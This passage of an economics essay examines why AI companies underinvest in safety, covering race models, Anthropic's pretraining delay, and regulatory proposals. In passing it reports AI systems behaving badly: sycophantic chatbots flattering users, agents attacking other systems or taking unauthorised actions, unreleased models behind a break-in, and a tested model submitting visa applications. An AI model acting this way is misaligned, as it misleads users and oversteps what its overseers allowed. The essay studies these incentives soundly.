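Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these people spent less time with others. But people may have turned to chatbots because they were becoming lonelier, and almost two-thirds didn't answer the second survey. About a quarter of those who answered had stopped using chatbots.

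The clearest changes to these products have followed lawsuits. After families sued over the deaths of teenagers, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Character.AI gave up some of its most devoted users by doing this, and would have had little reason to do so just to attract customers. Parental controls work partly by involving an adult who isn't attached to the chatbot and can act on warning signs.

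### When customers correct the problem

Customers can correct a risky product if they notice the harm soon enough, realise what caused it, and can easily switch. The GPT-4o update met these conditions, because its flattery was so obvious that people noticed within days and OpenAI could restore the old version almost immediately. A business that finds invented facts in a product's output during a trial can likewise choose another supplier before signing a contract.

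Advice about a quarrel usually fails the first condition. A person who doesn't apologise may lose a friend months later and will never know whether an apology would have helped. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so they had little reason to penalise it for bias. A person attached to a companion chatbot may notice the harm and still find it painful to leave.

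Some people do recognise flattery and change how they use chatbots because of it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped having conversations with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks. Many users believed that companies made their models sycophantic to keep people engaged. But a user who cuts back and still pays the same subscription gives the company little reason to change.

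Business buyers can reduce the reward for flattery because the person who chooses the software often isn't the person it flatters. An employer buying a tool for its engineers will care more about whether their code works than about whether the tool praised it. This protection disappears when the business earns money from its users' approval. A company that builds a relationship-advice app on someone else's model, and judges the app by star ratings and return visits, has the same reason to prefer a flattering model as a provider selling directly to consumers. It would have a better reason to choose an honest model if it asked users several months later how the advice had turned out and tied its product managers' pay to the answers.

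## Why do companies in a race spend less on safety than they would like?

Users can reward unsafe behaviour by preferring it, but competition between AI developers can weaken safety more directly. A company that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. If every company responds by testing less, they all sell riskier systems than any of them wanted to.

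In most industries, companies are careful because customers avoid unsafe products, victims sue and regulators impose penalties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, argues that these pressures will probably be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and the law can't always make the developer pay for it. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

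Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish will earn the most. One of them cuts its safety testing to move faster. Its rivals are now less likely to win, so they cut theirs too. They finish in about the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would be better off if none of them cut testing, yet each has a reason to cut it. A price war has the same structure, but it benefits customers.

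Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they still run safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers have made selling unsafe drugs expensive, which limits how much a company can profit from neglecting safety.

The argument assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and see what customers want, so they present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. Who is competing also matters. In Tsoy's model, competition among deployers tends to raise safety spending, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs. Developers in a race, however, collect the reward for speed before most accidents happen.

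### When would rivals cooperate?

The table gives a simple version of the problem for two companies. The numbers are one company's profit, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 5 | 1 |

Rushing earns the company 1 more whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush, and each gets 1 instead of 4.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Companies are more likely to be careful when they gain a lot from all being careful (the 4), when a careful company loses little if its rival rushes (the 0), when overtaking a careful rival brings little advantage (the 5), and when everyone does badly if they all rush (the 1). The fifth factor is trust between the companies.

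Trust doesn't solve the problem in the table, because a company does better by rushing even when it is certain its rival will be careful. But if large customers avoided a company that rushed when a careful competitor was available, lowering the 5 to 3, a company would do better to be careful whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful. If a careful company also kept more of its business when its rival rushed, raising the 0 to 0.5, a chance of just over one in three would be enough.

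A regulator could remove the need for trust by fining any company that rushed. With a fine of 2, rushing would earn 3 against a careful rival and −1 against one that rushed. Being careful would earn 4 and 0 in the same two cases, so it would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

### Racing for a prize nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it slows the company down and so lowers its chance of being first.

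Companies with more rivals put a larger share of their resources into speed rather than safety, even if the industry as a whole has no more to spend. In a simple model, a company's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If it has one equal rival, speeding up by 10% raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. If it has nine, the same speedup raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, a relative gain of about 9%. The company's own safety work matters only if its system wins, so it weighs the safety it gives up against the relative gain in its chance of winning, which is larger when it has more rivals.

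When more than a critical number of companies are racing, they keep going even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the race, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose four equal companies are racing to build AGI. Whichever one builds it, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 40. Even the winner therefore expects to lose 30 on average, so all four would prefer that nobody built AGI. But each company stays in the race because it expects to lose 50 if it drops out while the others continue, and only 45 if it stays and has a one in four chance of winning.

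The size of the catastrophe does not affect this decision. If each company lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, dropping out would be worth −500 and staying in the race −495, so staying would still be better by 5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same result from a different model, in which the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of each company's choice between waiting and deploying.

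However, my example's arithmetic works only if dropping out leaves the risk unchanged.

If having one fewer competitor cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 44%, dropping out would be worth −44 and would be the better choice. If a catastrophe were worth −1,000, a fall of just over half a percentage point would be enough to make dropping out better. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that pausing can be the best choice for everyone if a losing company's AI could also cause a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which can also increase the danger.

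Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that restricting resources can make AGI less safe. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, they spend some of the extra on safety, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives goes down. Suppose a company spends 6 units of computing on speed and 4 on safety, and a government cap then cuts its total to 8. If it fears falling behind and cuts its spending on speed by only half a unit, its safety spending drops to 2.5. AGI arrives later, but with less safety work done. When there are many companies, extra resources increase the risk, so a cap is more likely to help. It is hard to say which case describes today's industry, because the number of companies at which extra resources start to increase the risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and people disagree widely about that.

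A company can sometimes slow its rivals by promising to slow down itself. If they believe the promise, they have less need to rush and can spend more on safety, and all the companies may end up better off. Rivals won't believe the promise if the company could secretly speed up again, so it probably has to come with outside inspection.

The model also suggests that a company might ask for regulation because rules that bind everyone would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. A company may also support a rule because it hurts competitors, as in the logging example. One way to tell these motives apart is to see whether the company supports limits that would slow it down as much as they would slow its smaller rivals.

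### Why people who fear AI keep building it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A company that builds AI despite such a belief could be in the kind of race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, where nobody wants the prize. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives different reasons for building AI. He thinks that its benefits are very large and that a careful developer can make the whole industry safer. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

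A commenter on LessWrong illustrated this reasoning with numbers. A company that thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if it leads, but only a 60% chance if someone else does, would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But every company can reason this way. If each believes it is the safest, they will all continue, even though at most one of them can be right.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

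In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

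Anthropic slowed down without any agreement from its rivals, which the simplest race model would not predict. It had been retreating from promises to act alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that it dropped its core commitment to pause when safeguards weren't ready. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a delay under the newer policy lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up its lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October filing for a stock market listing and concluded that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

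A month later Anthropic did slow down alone, but by less than the few months that typically separate the leading companies. So a company in a race may be willing to give up part of its lead for safety, even if it isn't willing to fall behind. A delay that continued after a rival had overtaken the company would be a better test.

The table shows median estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much the delay and two longer-lasting measures would achieve (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In the last two rows, the company must wait before using each new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

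| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
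| 60–90 day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because it affects one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. The 2–3 days also measure only the postponement, not the benefit of the security and alignment work Anthropic wanted the time for. If that work succeeds, the delay could be worth much more than a few days.

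Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone with access to the company's computing records could check this by comparing its earlier schedule with what it did in November and December. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators whose access is similar to employees', so this check may be possible.

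It is too early to know whether the delay will slow anyone else. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already paused some training in the summer. They did so amid concern about AI agents that had attacked other systems or taken unauthorised actions. Those pauses suggest that companies will stop for a danger they have just seen, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping for one they only predict.

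### What safety could cost Anthropic

Anthropic has unusual protection from investors who might want it to spend less on safety. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial stake generally choose a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

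None of this protects Anthropic from its competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a warning to investors that the business will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own models. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company has $895.4 billion of computing commitments and had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. A company with such commitments needs its sales to keep growing. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks whether the people with authority to pause a release could still use that authority after a missed revenue target.

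The filing also describes costs beyond computing and testing. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. This was more than a routine warning, because the government had already acted against the company.

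Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic says little in the filing about risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so it mostly covers the private return on safety rather than the social return.

### Do staff and customers reward safety?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks fear that executives will choose profit over safety. We can't tell from anonymous interviews how common these views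 are, but we would expect them if competition were making companies less safe than their own staff want.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and pointed to its training delay. It also argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Some people in the industry would like companies to keep their most powerful models for themselves and sell only products built with those models. A company would probably lose less this way than by not training the model at all, because it could still use the model for research. But this would do little about the danger from internal use, and unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

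Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many of the people Anthropic has hired chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, part of the return on a safety measure comes from easier recruitment, which a calculation based only on accidents and sales would leave out.

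The evidence for this is Amodei's own experience, and companies may be interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism should also work much better for published safety techniques than for delays, because a rival can copy a technique without losing its place in the race, but gives up the chance to overtake if it copies a delay. Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over others when it is ahead, but speeds up the field by being ahead.

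The AI Futures Project doubts that careful companies can reduce the risks as much as Amodei hopes. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably also an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

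Until there is such an agreement, Anthropic's strategy reduces the danger only if the safety its example brings to other companies outweighs the danger its speed adds to the race. Researchers could test part of Amodei's claim by choosing several practices that Anthropic introduced, such as access for outside evaluators, and recording which competitors adopted them, how soon, and whether a law or an incident forced them to. It would be much harder to estimate how fast other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

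### Why delay seldom pays for itself

Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. At the third-quarter rate, releasing that model six weeks late would cost the company about $780 million in sales. If a competitor also took 2% of Anthropic's business for a year, that would cost about another $1.4 billion. The delay would save very little, because the company would still be paying its researchers and most of its computing bills.

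The delay would therefore have to pay for itself almost entirely by avoiding losses. To recover even the $780 million, it would have to cut the chance of a $78 billion loss to Anthropic by one percentage point. Neither the company nor its customers could observe this benefit. If every developer delayed by six weeks, none would lose business to the others, and the $1.4 billion would disappear from the calculation. This helps explain why Amodei wants the government to help set the pace, and why, as Mills reports, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has promoted a proposal for industry-wide limits.

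Engineers have made misuse classifiers more than twenty times cheaper, and they can shorten some safety work, as OpenAI did when it cut the time needed to align a new model from nine months to three. But when a company delays in order to postpone dangerous capabilities, the benefit comes from the lost time itself, so engineers can't remove one without the other. Many of those capabilities are also ones the company hopes to sell or use in its research. The AI Futures Project estimates that delaying one training run gives up little progress and postpones little danger, while waiting before using each new model gives up much more progress and postpones much more danger.

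Some delays do benefit the company. A few more days of testing could have saved OpenAI from releasing and then withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Part of Anthropic's six weeks may benefit the company too, because stolen weights would let a competitor use a model that Anthropic had spent a great deal to train. That gives Anthropic a reason to prevent theft even if it ignores the harm a thief might do to others.

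## What should oversight require, and what can it leave to the market?

Governments can publish information about a safety measure, make companies pay for the harm they cause, subsidise the measure or require it by law. The right choice depends mainly on why companies haven't adopted the measure already.

Most companies will adopt a measure that cuts their running costs once they know about it, as they did with automatic review of coding agents. If they are overlooking one, a public body can test it and publish the results, or help the industry agree on a standard way to measure the saving. A legal requirement would mostly add paperwork, though a deadline could help if managers know about the saving and keep putting it off.

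When a safety measure pays off only through avoided losses or extra sales, the company's return depends on courts and customers. Liability makes the company pay for more of the harm it causes, and disclosure helps customers choose the safer product. For example, if providers had to publish how often their models guess, a hospital could avoid the ones that guess most. Disclosure would be less effective against flattery, because many users would still pick the flattering chatbot after seeing its score.

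Misuse classifiers and long delays mainly benefit people who aren't the company's customers. Liability can give the company a financial reason to adopt them if victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it, but a catastrophe could easily cost more than the company has. A government usually has to require or pay for measures like these. It also has to check that they are worth their cost to society. Requiring a person to approve every answer a chatbot gives would prevent some harm, but it would be absurdly expensive.

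Regulators often won't know whether a safety measure saves companies money, and companies have a reason to exaggerate the cost of anything that might become law. If few companies have adopted a measure a year after someone publishes good evidence that it saves money, it probably has a hidden cost, or something is stopping them. With ordinary failures, a regulator can therefore start with information and liability and add a rule if they don't work. It can't safely do this with catastrophes, because a catastrophe could be the first sign that the gentler approach had failed.

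### Which company should a rule apply to?

A safety standard can apply to the provider of a model, to the deployers that build products with it, or to both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard for deployers alone can make products less safe.

In their model, the regulator first announces any minimum standards. A provider and a deployer then agree how to split the revenue from a product. The provider makes the model safe to some level, and the deployer can raise that level before selling the product. Buyers pay more for a safer product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the simplest version is

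provider's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by provider)²

deployer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety added by deployer)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is 0.50, and each company earns about 0.19.

Suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, below its current 0.50. If the provider does no safety work, the deployer will supply all 0.40 itself, because it still makes a small profit. The provider then gets half of the revenue, 0.20, and spends nothing, so it earns slightly more than before. It therefore stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Without the rule, the provider would have earned less by stopping, because the deployer would have added only its usual 0.25.

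The table applies the same formulas to several rules.

| Rule | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer's product must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer's product must reach 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Provider's model must reach 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Provider's model must reach 0.50 and deployer's product 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

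In this example, a standard for the deployer backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. The provider ignores a lower standard. A standard above 0.50 improves safety, but the provider then does only enough to keep the deployer from giving up, and the deployer's profit disappears.

Under the last rule, both companies earn more than with no rule. They could have agreed to do the same work voluntarily, but the agreement would probably have failed. Once the provider had done its half, the deployer could have raised its profit from 0.25 to 0.31 by adding only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.50. That would have reduced the provider's profit to 0.13, so a provider that expected it would not have done its half. The rule makes both promises believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this as a reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

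Both proofs hold for any division of the revenue that leaves each company with a share. There is always some standard for deployers, set slightly below the existing level of safety, that will backfire. There is also always a pair of standards, slightly above what the two companies already do, that will leave both better off. This backfire does not occur in Tsoy's model, probably because deployers there already make up for any safety training the provider leaves out, so a weak standard gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

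Both companies gain in Laufer's model because buyers pay for every improvement in safety. Buyers won't pay much more for an AI model that refuses to help other people commit fraud, so a standard for misuse would probably cost both companies money. It could still be worth having, but its supporters shouldn't promise that the companies will profit. Laufer's model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number, which nobody can do yet.

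Oversight should avoid putting the whole burden of safety on deployers. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, when companies could work on performance as well as safety and the safety standard applied only to deployers, the provider worked only on performance and left safety to the deployer. Small businesses that use a model without modifying it would struggle to do that safety work themselves.

### Can governments pay for safety instead?

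*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that governments should reward safety, partly because rewards are easier to pass than rules. Arbel, a law professor, wrote in April that American politicians had little interest in binding AI rules. That has changed since the Hugging Face break-in, and Congress had three serious proposals by December. But Arbel also thinks rewards would be useful alongside rules, because researchers don't yet know enough about safety to write good standards.

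Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act. That law gave drug companies a credit for developing treatments for rare diseases, and regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. In Arbel's view, AI companies also have the money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team got only 1% to 2%.

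Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10% of the price, when they buy AI services with a safety certificate. Foreign providers would have a reason to earn the certificate too, as foreign manufacturers did when the United States subsidised efficient appliances. Companies with good safety records could get priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances. For companies that worry about rivals copying their safety research, Arbel suggests patents that anyone could license at a modest price.

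A company could relabel ordinary work as safety research to collect a subsidy. Many safety tests mostly measure ability, so a team that makes a model more capable can often report a better safety score. Arbel accepts that this is a real concern, but replies that AI companies already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would make little sense for them to risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy.

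This is a good answer to the fear that the credit would speed up AI development, but a weaker one to the fear that taxpayers would get nothing for their money. Suppose a company already spends $100 million a year on safety and $400 million on research that arguably improves a safety score. A 20% credit pays it $20 million for the safety work it was already doing. It would need only a generous definition of safety to claim the research as well and receive $100 million in total.

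The government could pay the credit only on spending above the company's past average. It would then avoid paying for work the company was already doing, but the company would be more tempted to relabel new work as safety research. Auditors would have to check whether the research makes models safer than others of similar ability. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal have designed audits for such a credit, but judging AI research is harder than judging whether a disease is rare.

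A partial subsidy works only for measures that almost pay for themselves. If a measure costs 10 and returns 9 to the company, a 20% credit turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1. If the measure returns only 1, the government has to cover more than 90% of the cost.

Arbel hopes that prestige can give organisations some of the incentive to work on safety. The government could award a medal to about three organisations a year for breakthroughs in safety research, and an independent body could run a public leaderboard. Arbel's precedents are the Baldrige award for quality, whose benefits one official analysis put at 820 times its costs, and OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have about half their industries' usual injury rates. But as Levine pointed out, a company needs a low injury rate to join those programmes, so the comparison is little evidence of what they achieve.

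Arbel also says that companies can't reliably fake prestige. That may be true of a medal from expert judges, but a leaderboard is only as reliable as its tests, and some current safety tests give weak models high marks because they fail at harmful tasks. Recognition could still help a company recruit, which might be enough to get it to publish a safety technique, but it won't make up for the sales the company loses by delaying a model.

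### Does outside money replace the companies' own?

After the Hugging Face break-in, some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk argued against funding ordinary safety work. They said an AI company will do as much of this work as its commercial interests justify, so if a charity or government does part of it, the company will do less and the total will stay the same. They think this matters more now, because the break-in gave companies a stronger commercial reason to invest in security.

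The deployers in Tsoy's model behave this way. If a charity gave one of them a few safety training examples, that deployer would buy fewer of its own.

But the result depends on whether the government gives the deployer examples or subsidizes their purchase. The earlier deployer, which bears a quarter of the harm from accidents, buys only 500 examples. If a government gives it 750 examples, at a cost of $750, the deployer stops buying its own and ends up with 750, a gain of 250. The 75% subsidy in the earlier table costs the government the same $750 but raises the total to 1,000, a gain of 500. The subsidy adds twice as many examples because it makes the deployer want more safety, whereas the gift mostly replaces examples the deployer would have bought.

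Outside money should achieve more when it funds work that companies wouldn't have done themselves. A company may skip a measure because it doesn't know the measure would pay for itself, or because it expects rivals to get most of the benefit. Some work is valuable only if an outsider does it, such as auditing a company's safety claims or developing ways to verify an international agreement. If a company is likely to do a piece of work next year anyway, that is a good reason not to fund that work, but a poor reason to stop funding safety research in general.

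It also rests on reasoning rather than on data about what companies do when a topic gets outside funding. A funder could test it by finding topics where grants rose suddenly and checking whether AI companies then moved researchers away from those topics faster than from others.

Fixing small, visible failures may reduce the pressure for rules that would prevent large ones. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that visible failures produce action, since lawsuits and stronger bills followed it. But leaving known problems unfixed would hurt people in the meantime, and nobody can guarantee that the next failure will be small. Requiring companies to report incidents and near misses is a better way to get the same warning, because the public can then learn from failures that a company caught in time.

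### The case against rules

Rules can be very expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites California's estimate that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with its consumer privacy law. In American nuclear plants, quality requirements add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to that of steel. After the European Union introduced its data protection law, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared, and one study estimates that the value consumers got from apps also fell by about a third.

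These figures show that a rule can cost far more than the paperwork it creates. The largest loss may be products that nobody builds, which are easy to overlook because their would-be customers never find out what they missed. Most of the figures leave out the benefits of the rules, so they don't show that the rules were mistakes.

Large companies can usually afford to comply with a rule more easily than small ones. A $2 million evaluation costs 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, and 20% for one with $10 million. Lawmakers often respond by exempting smaller developers. California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to disclose more about safety, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When experts proposed this threshold in 2023, that much computing cost about $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will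 cover smaller companies unless lawmakers change it or add a minimum training cost.

Large companies can also influence the content of rules. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already under discussion and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model from being released. Even a company with a reputation for caution may therefore support a weak rule.

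Early rules can also commit an industry to a bad method. Suppose a law in 2025 had required every provider to use the best misuse classifiers then available. A year later, Anthropic had a far cheaper replacement for its own version. The law would have kept providers paying for the old design until lawmakers amended it. If it had instead specified how much misuse a provider had to stop, providers could have switched at once. This is a good reason to prefer flexible rules, as the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis recommends, provided the regulator can measure the result.

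Regulators can be slow, too. O'Keefe and Frazier note that American agencies took an average of 1,675 days to complete an environmental impact statement, according to a 2014 government report. A licensing office that took a tenth as long would delay each AI model by more than five months.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. AI agents could test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write the required reports and train staff. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. They call this condition an automatability trigger.

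One proposed example is a law that would ban exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Human experts currently do much of the testing for this ability, which a small developer may not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect only one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could do the job. The test would have to be available to every affected company for at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each.

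Even with such an accurate test, people would need to check its warnings. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test would flag about 5 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false. O'Keefe and Frazier plan for this by requiring the test to produce a summary that a person can review.

A trigger limits the cost for every company, whereas an exemption only spares the small ones. With a trigger, software companies also know that they will have customers if they build a good compliance tool. But the large AI developers, which may be best placed to build the tool, would have a reason not to, because the law can't bind them until the tool exists. Governments could get around this by funding independent developers or offering a prize.

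The bigger risk, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities arrive before compliance becomes cheap. Suppose a rule would prevent $50 million of harm a year and cost companies $10 million a year now, or $1 million a year once AI can do the compliance work. If AI can't do that work for another two years, waiting saves companies $20 million but allows $100 million of harm. Waiting makes sense only if the rule would currently cost more than it is worth. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by setting a latest start date, or by making the rule take effect at once if a model shows the dangerous ability.

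Automation also can't make every rule cheap to follow. Some tests need people, and AI agents can't guard a data centre. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, better compliance software won't shorten the wait. Lower compliance costs make regulation easier to justify, but they don't make it unnecessary, because companies may leave out even a cheap safeguard if it saves them nothing.

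### Where American law stands

The United States has no federal law that sets safety standards for the most advanced models and has relied mainly on agreements with companies, although some are less voluntary than they sound. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July.

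A second executive order followed in September, along with an accord between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

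The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to form safety monitoring teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies write the standards and choose the auditors. This arrangement may help their executives and boards find problems that would cost the company money, but it gives them little new reason to protect anyone else.

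The administration has been firmer about reporting. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force's statement gave no penalties for companies that don't comply (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later, the task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

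If companies report incidents, insurers could use the information to price risks, provided the government shares it with them. But without penalties, a company has a strong reason not to report an embarrassing incident that nobody else has noticed.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress is considering much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

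Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

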